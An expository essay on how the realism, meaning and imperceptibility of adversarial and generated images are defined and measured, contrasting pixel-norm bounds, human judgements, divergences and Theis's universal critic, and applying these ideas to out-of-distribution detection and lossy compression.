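# What makes an image realistic: definitions of realism and meaning, and their role in judging generated and adversarial images

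## Three questions asked of an attacked or generated image

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "green lizard" or "bicycle". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from many labelled examples, and researchers have known how to make them fail for more than a decade. An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately makes to cause a model to err, a definition adopted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Papers on such attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacked model gives a wrong answer. On its own, this rate is easy to inflate with changes that nobody would call an attack, such as painting the whole picture black, which would probably stop the classifier from returning "green lizard".

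The photograph of the green lizard comes from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) used it in *SCOOTER*, a study of whether people notice adversarial changes. Six attack programs each altered the photograph until a classifier mislabelled it, and three of them did so by changing its colours. The simplest of these, which Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) introduced in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describes every pixel by its hue, saturation and brightness. It shifts hue and saturation by the same random amounts across the whole picture, leaves brightness unchanged, and tries new shifts until the classifier's label changes. A later program, Natural Color Fool, divides the picture into regions and recolours each one with colours from a reference set of photographs. On the lizard photograph, it produced a strong red that Fazlija and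 colleagues describe as unrealistic.

The classifier was wrong all six times. It is harder to say whether the attacks worked, because that also depends on three other questions: whether the picture still looks real, whether it still shows a lizard, and whether a viewer would notice that someone had changed it.

### How the answers come apart

Realism is the degree to which an image looks like a plausible sample from a stated source of images. A probability distribution can describe the source by specifying how likely each possible image is. A distribution over photographs, for example, produces lizards and kitchens fairly often and television static almost never. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives the example of a scanned handwritten digit, which is realistic among handwritten digits but unrealistic among photographs. Realism also depends on which photographs make up the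 source. Fazlija and colleagues point out that many ImageNet pictures are old, low in resolution and unevenly lit, so an altered picture with the same defects fits that source well, even if it would look odd among photographs from a recent phone.

The semantics of a picture is what it shows. This also needs a stated standard, most often the label that people give the picture. An attack preserves semantics if the changed picture keeps the original's meaning under that standard.

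If an attacker swaps the lizard for a convincing photograph of a snake, the result is realistic, but a classifier that returns "snake" has made no mistake. Hosseini and Poovendran raised this problem to distinguish their attack from an earlier one that used a generative model (a program that learns from example pictures to produce new ones of the same kind). They wrote that the earlier attack's pictures looked natural but might belong to a different class from the original.

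A child's felt-tip drawing of a lizard has the opposite properties, since nearly everybody would call it a lizard but nobody would take it for a photograph. Hosseini and Poovendran cite psychological work on "shape bias", the finding that people naming an unfamiliar object rely more on its shape than on its size or texture. Their own method produces milder examples of recognisable but unrealistic images. The further they push the saturation up or down, the less the picture looks like a natural colour photograph, but the object stays recognisable.

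Researchers who ask whether people notice a change to an image do not always say whether those people can compare it with the original. From here on, imperceptibility means that people do not rate a changed image as more modified than an unchanged one, and the raters need not see the original. A stricter test shows them both versions side by side. A recolouring could pass the first test and fail the second. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) starts from the fact that a single greyscale picture has several natural colourings. If an attacker turned the wall behind the lizard from grey to beige, a person who saw only the beige version would have no reason to suspect a change, but it would be obvious next to the original. The actual attacks in *SCOOTER* did not pass even the first test. Raters who saw one picture at a time on average judged the output of all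 six to be modified.

Which of these conditions matters depends on what the attacker wants, and Gilmer and colleagues describe several cases. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight, so only the content has to survive. A group banned from a building may want to get one of its members past a face-recognition camera while guards look on. That person needs a disguise that passes for a real face, but it does not have to resemble anyone in particular. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system in which the attacker would need an altered version that nobody could tell from the original. They found no compelling example, although a less visible change often helps.

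This is awkward, because the undetectable change was the case that most of the research literature had in mind.

### The norm bound as a stand-in

To a computer a colour picture is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. Subtract the original picture $x$ from the changed one and what remains is another list, the perturbation $\delta$. A pixel norm measures the size of that list with a single number. For $p \geq 1$ the usual family is

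$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the $L_p$ norm adds up all the changes, and with $p = 2$ it gives straight-line distance. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest change matters, which gives the $L_\infty$ norm. Researchers also use "$L_0$", which counts the altered pixels.

An attack under a norm bound looks for the most damaging change of limited size. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the standard version as

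$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255} L(f(x+\delta), y),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The bound of 8/255 means that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on its scale of 255. The usual procedure works out, for every value in the picture, which direction raises the loss. It moves each value a little that way, cuts back whatever has gone past the bound, and repeats.

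The bound is attractive because nobody has to look at the pictures. The attacker starts from a real photograph with a known label, and if no pixel value has changed much, it seems safe to assume that the result still looks like a photograph, still deserves its label and escapes notice. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) states part of this assumption, that attacks under a norm bound get their visual realism from closeness to a real input. A program can check the bound exactly, but no comparable check exists for whether an image still looks like a lizard. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced a reported break of his own defence to a bug that let changes accumulate over successive rounds, to as much as 160/255, and the other team acknowledged the mistake.

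But the assumption is wrong in both directions. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel is hard to see, yet Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images it counts as a large change under any of these norms. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about a slight rotation. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a handwritten digit that is closer to digits of other classes than to noisy copies of itself under each of $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$. He attributes the popularity of norms to their being convenient to program and to study mathematically.

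The opposite failure, in which a perturbation with a small norm changes the picture's meaning, does more damage to reported results. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a classifier to withstand the 8/255 attack on CIFAR10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. When they attacked it on all 10,000 test pictures, it failed on 2,629. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then relabelled those pictures. The researchers accepted a picture as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence, and 727 pictures failed even this lenient test. Some of these no longer showed anything clear, but in 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the classifier because the attack had in effect drawn an object of that class.

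The evidence comes from only three raters, all from the same team, and pictures this small are hard to label even without an attack. However, the raters were about 25% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, so poor picture quality cannot be the whole explanation. It probably matters that the classifier had been hardened. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures made to attack hardened networks misled people more easily. Fort reports similar, though limited, evidence for his own defence. At a lecture, he showed two pictures altered within the 8/255 bound and gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had.

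The opposite error also occurs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack on handwritten digits that changes what the image shows without changing the classifier's answer. Training against norm-bounded changes had made the classifiers insensitive to differences that people rely on, and the attack could reduce their true accuracy to the level of random guessing. Counting changed answers would have missed all of these mistakes.

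Recent papers still use the bound but claim less for it. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls the relation between pixel norms and human perception "not straightforward". *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) applies the 8/255 limit to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, but does not claim that the changes are invisible. It also reports a second distance, LPIPS. As *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, LPIPS compares two images by their representations, the lists of numbers by which a neural network encodes them, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. The attacked images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 from their originals. Saving an image again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, and trimming two pixels and resizing gave 0.074.

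### Dropping the bound

Attackers had a practical reason to abandon the norm, because defenders had built their defences around it. Hosseini and Poovendran tried their colour shifts on a network trained against norm-bounded changes, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% on ordinary test pictures to 8.4%. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, so the special training gave almost no protection. Recolouring is one way to make an unrestricted adversarial example, which is one whose changes are not limited by any pixel-distance bound. *ColorFool* (2019) keeps its new colours within a natural range for particular kinds of region, on the reasoning that people accept a wall in many colours but a face or a sky in few.

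Other attacks do not start from an original photograph, so the question of whether anyone would notice a change does not apply. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) uses a generative model $g$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a requested class $y$ into a picture. It searches for a $z$ for which the classifier $f$ returns a different class, so that $f(g(z,y)) \neq y$. If the generator is perfect, each such picture is a real mistake by the classifier, but a picture from an imperfect generator may not show the requested class, such as a lizard, at all.

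Many newer attacks rely on diffusion models, which learn to remove varying amounts of noise added to pictures. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. An attacker can also encode an existing photograph in such a model, change the encoding slightly and decode it. This can alter textures and background objects in ways that no pixel bound would allow.

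Evaluators had reason to move away from pixel bounds because they wanted to measure how models fare against real attackers, who have no reason to respect such bounds. Gilmer and colleagues remark that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle. A picture that isn't close to a labelled photograph can't inherit its label, so human judges had to supply one. An attack counted only if the judges were unanimous and the model confidently gave the other answer. The rules didn't mention realism, so a clear drawing of a bicycle would presumably have qualified.

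People can give very different answers about meaning and realism for the same set of images. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* reports both for 4,800 generated adversarial images, mostly of scenes such as rooms and buildings. The majority label of three paid workers matched the intended label 99.2% of the time. In the realism test, the images scored between 70.8% and 74.3%, less than four points below the same generator's unaltered output. Nearly all the shortfall in realism therefore came from the generator and very little from the attack, which a single combined score for meaning and realism would hide.

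Human judges are slow, though. Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to ten submissions a day because people had to check them all. Researchers are therefore interested in automatic substitutes, either distances between representations or a vision-language model that rates the picture, as GPT-4o did for Fazlija and colleagues. Like the pixel norm, these substitutes replace a human judgement with a computed number, and researchers have to test them against human judgements before relying on them.

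## Mathematical definitions of realism

A program that judges realism needs a critic, a function that scores how unrealistic an image is. The score should be low for a plausible sample from the source and high for anything else. In his 2024 position paper, Theis reviews the candidate functions and argues that the most popular ones fail, some on examples as simple as a coin.

He separates two uses of a critic. The easier one is sorting a fixed set of images into realistic and unrealistic ones. The critic is much harder to build if it must stay reliable under optimisation, in which a program changes an image step by step to lower the critic's score. The program will find every kind of unrealistic image that the critic wrongly gives a low score, and the critic's designers often learn of these weaknesses only then. An attacker optimises in this way when they add a critic to an attack to keep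 the altered lizard looking natural.

Below, $P$ is the distribution of the source and all logarithms are to base 2. The quantity $-\log P(x)$ is then the length, in bits, of the description that an ideal code built for $P$ would give $x$. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and rarer outcomes take more.

### High probability

The obvious measure of realism is probability, since an image that is very unlikely under $P$ would seem not to have come from $P$. Theis finds this reasoning throughout machine learning, both in anomaly detection and in methods meant to make synthetic images more realistic.

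His counterexample is a computer program that simulates a slightly biased coin. Suppose a 1 has probability 0.51 and the program tosses 100 times. The tosses are independent, so their negative log-probabilities add up. Each 1 adds $-\log 0.51 \approx 0.971$ bits and each 0 adds $-\log 0.49 \approx 1.029$ bits. A sequence of 100 ones therefore totals about 97.1 bits, while a jumbled sequence of 51 ones and 49 zeros totals about 100. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, so the run of ones is about seven times as probable as any particular jumbled sequence of this kind. It is the most probable sequence of all, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a bug.

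The program hardly ever produces the sequence of 100 ones because there are so many jumbled sequences. About $10^{29}$ sequences have exactly 51 ones, and only one has 100.

One possible repair to the definition is to measure the probability of some feature, such as the number of ones, which would expose the bug. But a critic that looks at a single feature will miss other faults, such as a sequence that alternates strictly between 0 and 1. Adding a test for that sequence alone does little harm, since its probability is only about $2^{-100}$, but every other sequence has roughly the same probability, so a critic with a test for each of them would reject everything. Continuous data add another problem, because they have a density instead, and density depends on how the numbers are represented. Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution, whose density is highest near zero. If one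 records $e^{-x}$ instead of $x$, the same data have a flat density, so no value is preferable to any other.

The same failure occurs with images. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. The search returned blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Density rose as the size of the compressed image file fell. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found a similar result with older kinds of generative model. They trained a model called Glow on the CIFAR10 image collection. It gave higher probability to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR10 images, and the highest probability to images of a single flat colour.

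To isolate the cause, Serrà and colleagues took images of pure random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, until each image was one flat colour. The log-probability rose steadily as the blocks grew. Across all their collections, the correlation between an image's log-probability and its compressed size was stronger than −0.9 for the models trained on CIFAR10. These models largely measure how simple an image is. An attacker who maximised log-probability to make a recoloured lizard look natural would probably produce a blurred image.

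### Typicality

Information theorists would not find the coin example surprising. They have long known that a real sample is almost never the most probable one, and that its cost in bits lands close to the average cost. The average cost is called the entropy, written $H$. For a sequence of $N$ independent draws, the cost per draw approaches the entropy of a single draw as $N$ grows. The sequences that come within some small margin $\delta$ of it form the typical set:

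$$A_\delta^N = \Big\{x : \Big|-\tfrac{1}{N}\log P(x) - H\Big| < \delta\Big\}.$$

As a real sequence gets longer, the probability that it falls into this set approaches 1, whatever the margin. It therefore makes sense to score an image by how far its negative log-probability lies from the entropy, in either direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on this idea and reported that it detected several of the datasets to which generative models wrongly assign a high probability.

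Typicality correctly rejects 100 heads in a row when the coin has $P(1) = 0.51$. The entropy of 100 tosses is almost exactly 100 bits, and the negative log-probabilities of real sequences vary around it by only about 0.3 bits, so the all-heads sequence, at 97.1 bits, is far outside the normal range. But this depends entirely on the bias. If the coin is fair, every sequence of 100 tosses has a negative log-probability of exactly 100 bits, which is also the entropy. The typical set then contains every possible sequence, including 100 heads in a row.

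Theis's second counterexample is closer to images. Let $P$ be a distribution of noise in which each pixel is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The probability of an image then depends only on the sum of its squared pixel values. A program that optimised a photograph for typicality under $P$ would only adjust the contrast until this sum was typical, so the result would still be a photograph rather than noise.

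Theis explains that engineers can use the typical set to build efficient compression codes, even though it can hold many unrealistic members, because a code can tolerate them. Widening the margin so that each sequence takes one more bit to encode barely worsens the compression, but it may double the size of the set. A stricter notion, strong typicality, requires every symbol to occur about as often as its probability under $P$. This works for long sequences, but for a single object $x$ the formula reduces to $2 - 2P(x)$, which is equivalent to the definition discarded earlier.

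Realistic images can thus be expected to be typical, but many unrealistic images are typical too. Theis attributes the failures of probability and typicality to the same mistake. Both describe how $x$ would behave if it came from $P$, but the aim is to find out whether it did.

### Divergences and the ideal observer

Definitions based on divergences have been much more successful in practice. They compare two distributions, the source $P$ and the distribution $Q$ of whatever a generator or an attack produces. A large family of them has the form

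$$D_f[Q \,\|\, P] = \sum_x P(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function (one that curves upwards) with $f(1) = 0$. If the two distributions are equal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The choice $f(u) = u \log u$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average of $\log Q(x) - \log P(x)$ over images from $Q$. The choice $f(u) = \tfrac12|u-1|$ gives the total variation distance, or TV, which is half the sum of all the differences $|Q(x) - P(x)|$ and lies between 0 and 1. With either of these, zero divergence means that $Q$ and $P$ are the same distribution, so nobody could tell the generator's images from real ones, however many they looked at. This is what researchers mean by perfect realism.

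The total variation distance also has a concrete meaning. Imagine an observer who knows both distributions exactly. Someone tosses a fair coin, draws an image from $P$ or from $Q$ accordingly, and asks the observer which it was. The best strategy is to name whichever distribution gives the image the higher probability, and its success rate is

$$\sum_x \tfrac12 \max\big(P(x), Q(x)\big).$$

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference. The sum part contributes $\tfrac12$ in total, because each distribution adds up to 1, and the difference part contributes $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}$. So the ideal observer is right with probability

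$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

A TV of 0.2 allows at most 60% accuracy. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off with Strong Realism Constraints* (2025) gives the same formula for compressed data and concludes that, when TV is very small, the best possible judge does little better than chance. The formula also limits human judges' accuracy, but how close they come to that limit has to be measured by experiment.

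Summing over all possible images is infeasible, so researchers estimate divergences from samples. Adversarial training, the method behind generative adversarial networks, trains a neural network as a critic to give high scores to generated images and low scores to real ones. The gap between the average scores, with a correction that depends on $f$, is a lower bound on the divergence. For KL, the best critic is $\log Q(x) - \log P(x)$, up to a constant. Because it depends on $Q$, it goes out of date whenever the generator changes, which Theis blames for the instability of adversarial training. Other methods avoid a changing critic by comparing statistics of two sets of images. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of chosen features, and the Fréchet distance, the usual score for image generators, compares the mean and spread of representations.

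These measures compare distributions, so they don't help in judging a single image. An image can be treated as a distribution only by imagining a generator that always returns it. The KL from $P$ is then $-\log P(x)$ and the TV is $1 - P(x)$, so both depend only on the image's probability. This gives absurd results even for a flawless photograph. The TV would be almost 1, and an ideal observer who knew that the generator always returned this photograph would nearly always be right about whether an image was generated, although nothing is wrong with the photograph.

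*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) states the objection in general terms. When realism is defined by a divergence, it is a property of the whole ensemble, so it makes no sense to ask whether an individual image is realistic. People quickly spot what is wrong with one image, but they could not distinguish the full range of natural images from random draws out of a very large fixed collection. An attacker may need only one convincing image, so a definition of realism for attack research has to apply to individual images.

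### The universal critic

Theis derives his own proposal by treating realism as a choice between two hypotheses: $x$ came either from $P$ or from another distribution $Q$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the one that catches the most fakes compares $\log Q(x) - \log P(x)$ with a threshold. This rules out $P(x)$ on its own as a critic, because the best test depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

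The difficulty is that the judge seldom knows $Q$. A picture may be unrealistic because of heavy JPEG compression, or a clumsy recolouring, or a fault in a generator. Theis therefore gives each alternative $Q_n$ a weight $\pi_n$ and mixes them all:

$$S(x) = \sum_n \pi_n Q_n(x).$$

If one assumes only that some computable process made the image, the list must contain every distribution that a program can implement. Such a list exists because each program is a finite string of bits, so the programs can be numbered. The mixture is known as Solomonoff's probability, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1960. A natural choice of weights is $\pi_n = 2^{-\text{length}}$, where the length is the number of bits needed to describe the distribution. Then $\log(1/\pi_Q)$ is the complexity of $Q$, and simple explanations start with more weight than complicated ones.

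With this mixture as the alternative, the test becomes $\log S(x) - \log P(x)$. The last step is to replace $-\log S(x)$ with a more familiar quantity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. A million ones have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while for a million real coin tosses one can do little better than a program that quotes them in full. The two quantities differ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. This gives the universal critic:

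$$U(x) = -\log P(x) - K(x).$$

The first term is the length of $x$ in a code made for the source, and $K(x)$ is the length of its best description of any kind. $U(x)$ is therefore the number of bits one saves by giving up the assumption that $x$ came from $P$. For a real sample there is hardly anything to save. In a language where no program is the beginning of another, the values $2^{-K(x)}$ add up to at most 1, which means that

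$$\sum_x P(x)\, 2^{U(x)} \leq 1.$$

A real sample therefore scores $k$ bits or more with probability at most $2^{-k}$. Hamdi and colleagues require every critic in their theory to satisfy this inequality, and they show that any function that does is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

The formula can also be read as a statement about the probability of $P$ given $x$, which is what Theis found missing from the earlier definitions. If $P$ is itself on the list, with weight $\pi_P$, Bayes' rule gives

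$$\Pr(P \mid x) = \frac{\pi_P\, P(x)}{S(x)} = \pi_P\, 2^{-U(x)},$$

with $U$ in its $\log S - \log P$ form. Every additional bit of $U$ halves the probability that the image came from the source.

The coin with $P(1) = 0.51$ shows how the critic works. The values of $K$ in this table are assumed for illustration, because the true values depend on the programming language and are not computable in general.

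| 100 tosses | $-\log P(x)$ | $K(x)$, assumed | $U(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 97.1 | 15 | 82.1 |
| Strict alternation of 0 and 1 | 100.0 | 20 | 80.0 |
| A jumbled sequence | 100.0 | 100 | 0.0 |

The first two sequences stand out even though their probabilities are unremarkable. The scores for a fair coin would be nearly the same, at 85, 80 and 0. The critic also avoids the problem of testing too many features. One may still test for any particular sequence, but the length of the test's description counts against the score. "Alternate 0 and 1" is a short description, whereas singling out one jumbled sequence takes about 100 bits, which cancels whatever the test would have gained.

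Judged against photographs, a flat grey image gets a high score for the same reason as the run of ones. An image of random noise also gets a high score, but for a slightly different reason. No short program prints that exact image, but "independent noise in every pixel" is a short description of a distribution that gives the image far more probability than a distribution over photographs does.

Theis also shows that, for any computable alternative $Q$,

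$$U(x) \geq \log Q(x) - \log P(x) - \log\frac{1}{\pi_Q}.$$

The universal critic is at least as sensitive as a test designed specifically for $Q$, apart from a deduction for the complexity of $Q$. For a single image, this deduction could decide the result. For example, a program that describes an image from Hosseini and Poovendran's colour-shift attack as "an ordinary photograph with its colours shifted" would also have to describe ordinary photographs. Unless the programming language has that description built in, the program might well be longer than the picture, even though the English phrase is short. Theis leaves open how the choice of weights affects the number of images the critic needs.

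### From one image to many

The deduction matters less when the critic receives several images from the same origin. For a batch of $B$ images, Theis defines

$$U^B(x_1, \dots, x_B) = \log \sum_n \pi_n \prod_{b} Q_n(x_b) - \log \prod_b P(x_b).$$

Suppose that the images are independent draws from some computable $Q$. The sum contains a term for $Q$ itself, and leaving out all the other terms can only make it smaller. If one then takes the average over possible batches and divides by $B$, the score per image is at least

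$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q \,\|\, P] - \frac{1}{B}\log\frac{1}{\pi_Q}.$$

It is also at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q\,\|\,P]$. The KL divergence is the average evidence that each image contributes, and the complexity of $Q$ is subtracted only once for the whole batch.

If a faulty generator has a KL of 10 bits from real photographs and a complexity of 1,000 bits, the lower bound on the critic's score for one image is $10 - 1{,}000 = -990$, which guarantees nothing. The bound rises to 0 at 100 images, 9 bits per image at 1,000, and 9.9 at 10,000. The critic may score higher than this bound if some simpler distribution explains the images nearly as well. As the batch grows, the score per image approaches the KL, so the universal critic covers everything from judging one image to comparing two distributions.

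A generator that memorises its training photographs and returns one at random passes this test on batches of moderate size. Describing the generator requires writing out every stored photograph, so its complexity is very high and the lower bound is useless for such batches. Theis accepts this result because he considers the training images realistic, and nobody could tell a single training photograph from a single new one.

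The generator could be detected only when it repeats a photograph. With a million stored photographs, a batch of ten contains a repeat about once in 22,000 batches, whereas a batch of 5,000 almost always contains several. A repeat would raise the score sharply, because the second copy takes very few bits to describe given the first, but as many bits under $P$ as any new photograph. Whether a memorised photograph is good enough depends on the purpose. It will not satisfy someone who wants a generator to invent new pictures, but realism as defined here does not require originality.

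### Objections to the proposal

The most basic objection is that no program can compute $K(x)$. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that prints an image requires knowing which shorter programs ever finish running. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Theis accepts this and compares the universal critic to the Bayesian posterior, which also cannot be computed in most real problems but is still useful as a target for approximations.

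Hamdi and colleagues give a different answer, which suits their aim of proving that a compression method produces realistic output. In such a proof, only the imaginary critic has to compute $K$, and a method that satisfies this unbeatable critic will satisfy any weaker one, including a person. Hamdi and colleagues compare this to proofs in cryptography that allow the eavesdropper unlimited computing power. The argument is sound for a proof, but it is of no use to someone who needs to measure how realistic an altered photograph is.

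A second worry is that the critic may penalize flaws that no person would see. Hamdi and colleagues give an example using coin tosses. In a million fair tosses, the longest run of heads is usually about 20. Suppose a program generates tosses at random but caps every run of heads or tails at a length that grows extremely slowly with the length of the sequence. In a long enough sequence, every short pattern occurs about as often as it should, and only the missing long runs distinguish the output from fair tosses. A critic that measures the longest run will eventually detect this, and so will the universal critic. People who try to make up random sequences also leave out long runs.

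Theis replies that passing the universal critic is sufficient but not necessary for high perceptual quality. An image that passes should also satisfy people, given enough evidence, but an image that fails may still look perfect to them. He suggests that one could model human limits by including fewer alternatives in the mixture $S$, but he does not say which ones, and that choice would have to encode most of what one wants to know about human vision. The gap is serious for attack research because an attack may leave a faint regular trace in the pixels that a program can detect and a person cannot. The universal critic would penalize the attack for this trace even if only human judges matter.

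A more general objection is that an ideal of rational judgement is not a model of human sight. Theis acknowledges that his approach is normative, meaning that it describes how an idealised observer would judge. He hopes that people approximate this observer because they face a similar task, and he points out that human decisions often resemble Bayesian ones even though nobody derived Bayes' rule by studying the brain. He reports no experiment with human raters to test this hope.

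He gives one argument that the batched critic resembles people more closely than its rivals do. Critics that score one image at a time usually have no memory and will always give the same output the same score. A divergence corresponds to an observer who has already seen infinitely many examples. Human raters in a typical study see a stream of images and learn as they go, so they would soon notice if a generator kept returning the same face, even if the face looked real the first time. A batched critic similarly improves with a limited number of examples. This argument seems right, but it concerns how evidence builds up over several images, and it doesn't show that the critic's score for a single image depends on the same flaws that people notice.

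### Approximations that a computer can run

A lossless compressor, such as the one behind the PNG image format, offers a way around the uncomputable term. Its output, together with the program that unpacks it, is a complete description of the image, so the size of the compressed file gives an upper bound on $K(x)$, up to a constant. Serrà and colleagues used this bound in 2019, before Theis's paper, to solve a practical problem. They wanted to recognise images from outside a model's training collection, and the model's own probabilities favoured simple images so strongly that they were often worse than useless. Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's cost:

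$$-\log P(x) - L(x).$$

They justified it as a likelihood ratio between the trained model and a general-purpose model that corresponds to the compressor. This is Theis's formula with $L$ in place of $K$, and he cites their results as support for his definition.

Serrà and colleagues measured success by the chance that a random image from another collection gets a higher score than a random CIFAR10 training image. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the score ranks the images the wrong way round. The table gives some of their results for two generative models, Glow and PixelCNN++, with the FLIF compressor.

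| Other collection | Glow, $-\log P$ alone | Glow, minus compressed size | PixelCNN++, $-\log P$ alone | PixelCNN++, minus compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

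Theis's claim that the problem "virtually disappears" with the correction holds for the simple collections, where the change is dramatic. The gains on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet were modest with Glow, and the TinyImageNet score got worse with PixelCNN++. Even unseen images from CIFAR10 itself reached 0.618 with Glow, so 0.716 is not a strong signal.

However, the weak results on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet do not count against the score as a measure of realism. Both collections consist of ordinary photographs of other objects, which a critic for photographs in general should accept. The experiment tested whether an image came from a different collection, which is only sometimes the same as testing whether it looks real.

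The choice of compressor seems to matter little. Serrà and colleagues found large differences only in a few isolated cases, though better compressors did slightly better. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) ranks whole datasets by how well they compress and reports rank correlations of roughly 0.80 to 0.95 between PNG and several other methods. The idea also carries over to newer generators. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models and corrected for it with its own likelihood ratio. The results were comparable to those of the best detection methods built on generative models at the time.

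Theis sees another approximation in Poole and colleagues' 2023 method for making three-dimensional models from text. The method takes pictures of the unfinished model and adjusts it until a diffusion model finds them probable for the given text. On its own, this procedure just maximises probability, and it produced blurry scenes. It worked best with a very high setting of guidance, which subtracts the diffusion model's prediction without the text from its prediction with the text. At high settings, the method in effect maximises the ratio between a picture's probability given this text and its probability averaged over all texts. This average stands in for the mixture $S$. Theis thinks this is why the method works, though he offers the explanation after the fact. The method also tends to produce oversaturated colours, so the approximation is imperfect at best.

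These results don't show whether a computable critic can withstand optimisation. Serrà and colleagues tested images from existing collections or simple random processes, none of them altered to get a low score. A compressor also provides no smooth gradient for an optimiser to follow. Theis describes finding a differentiable version that is robust enough to optimise against as an open problem.

### What lossy compression shows about batch size

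The clearest use of these ideas so far is in the theory of lossy compression, which stores an image in fewer bits than an exact copy would need. Engineers traditionally kept each pixel of the restored image as close to the original as possible, but at small file sizes this leads to blur. Many researchers now also require realism, usually as a divergence of zero, or nearly zero, between restored and original images. This creates a three-way trade-off between file size, closeness to the original and realism.

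Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, explain why meeting this requirement can take many random bits. Suppose, in an invented example, that the images of a source carry 100,000 bits of information each and that every compressed file has 10,000 bits. If the program that restores the images makes no random choices, it can produce at most $2^{10{,}000}$ different images. Their distribution then has an entropy of at most 10,000 bits, so it cannot match the source's. The missing variety has to come from random numbers, and for the best trade-off the compressing and restoring programs must share them in advance. For many sources, the amount needed is the entropy of the source minus the size of the file, which here is 90,000 random bits for each image.

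But neural compression systems do not seem to need large amounts of shared randomness in practice. Hamdi and Gündüz know of none whose makers reported such a need. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz had argued in 2025 that the definition of realism was at fault. They replaced the divergence with critics that inspect a batch of restored images. For every critic that a program can compute, or at least approximate from below, they required the average score to stay bounded as the images get larger. This requirement is manageable because a method that satisfies a universal critic satisfies all the others.

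They proved that shared randomness brings no benefit as long as the batch does not grow exponentially with the size of the image. A fully deterministic method reaches the same minimum file size as the best method under the divergence requirement. For the proof, they filled a codebook, the list of images that the restoring program can output, with random draws from the source. Each entry is then realistic by construction, so a critic could object only to the limited number of entries, which it can detect when an entry repeats. The chance of a repeat in a batch of $B$ images is at most about $B^2/2^R$, where $R$ is the file size in bits. For a million images and 100-bit files, this bound is around $2^{-60}$.

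If the batch is larger than the number of possible images, the critics' requirement becomes equivalent to matching the distribution, and shared randomness is again necessary for the best trade-off. No human judge will ever see a batch that large, because there are about $2^{24{,}576}$ possible images even at the small size of CIFAR10 pictures. How much shared randomness a method needs for batch sizes between the two extremes is still an open question.

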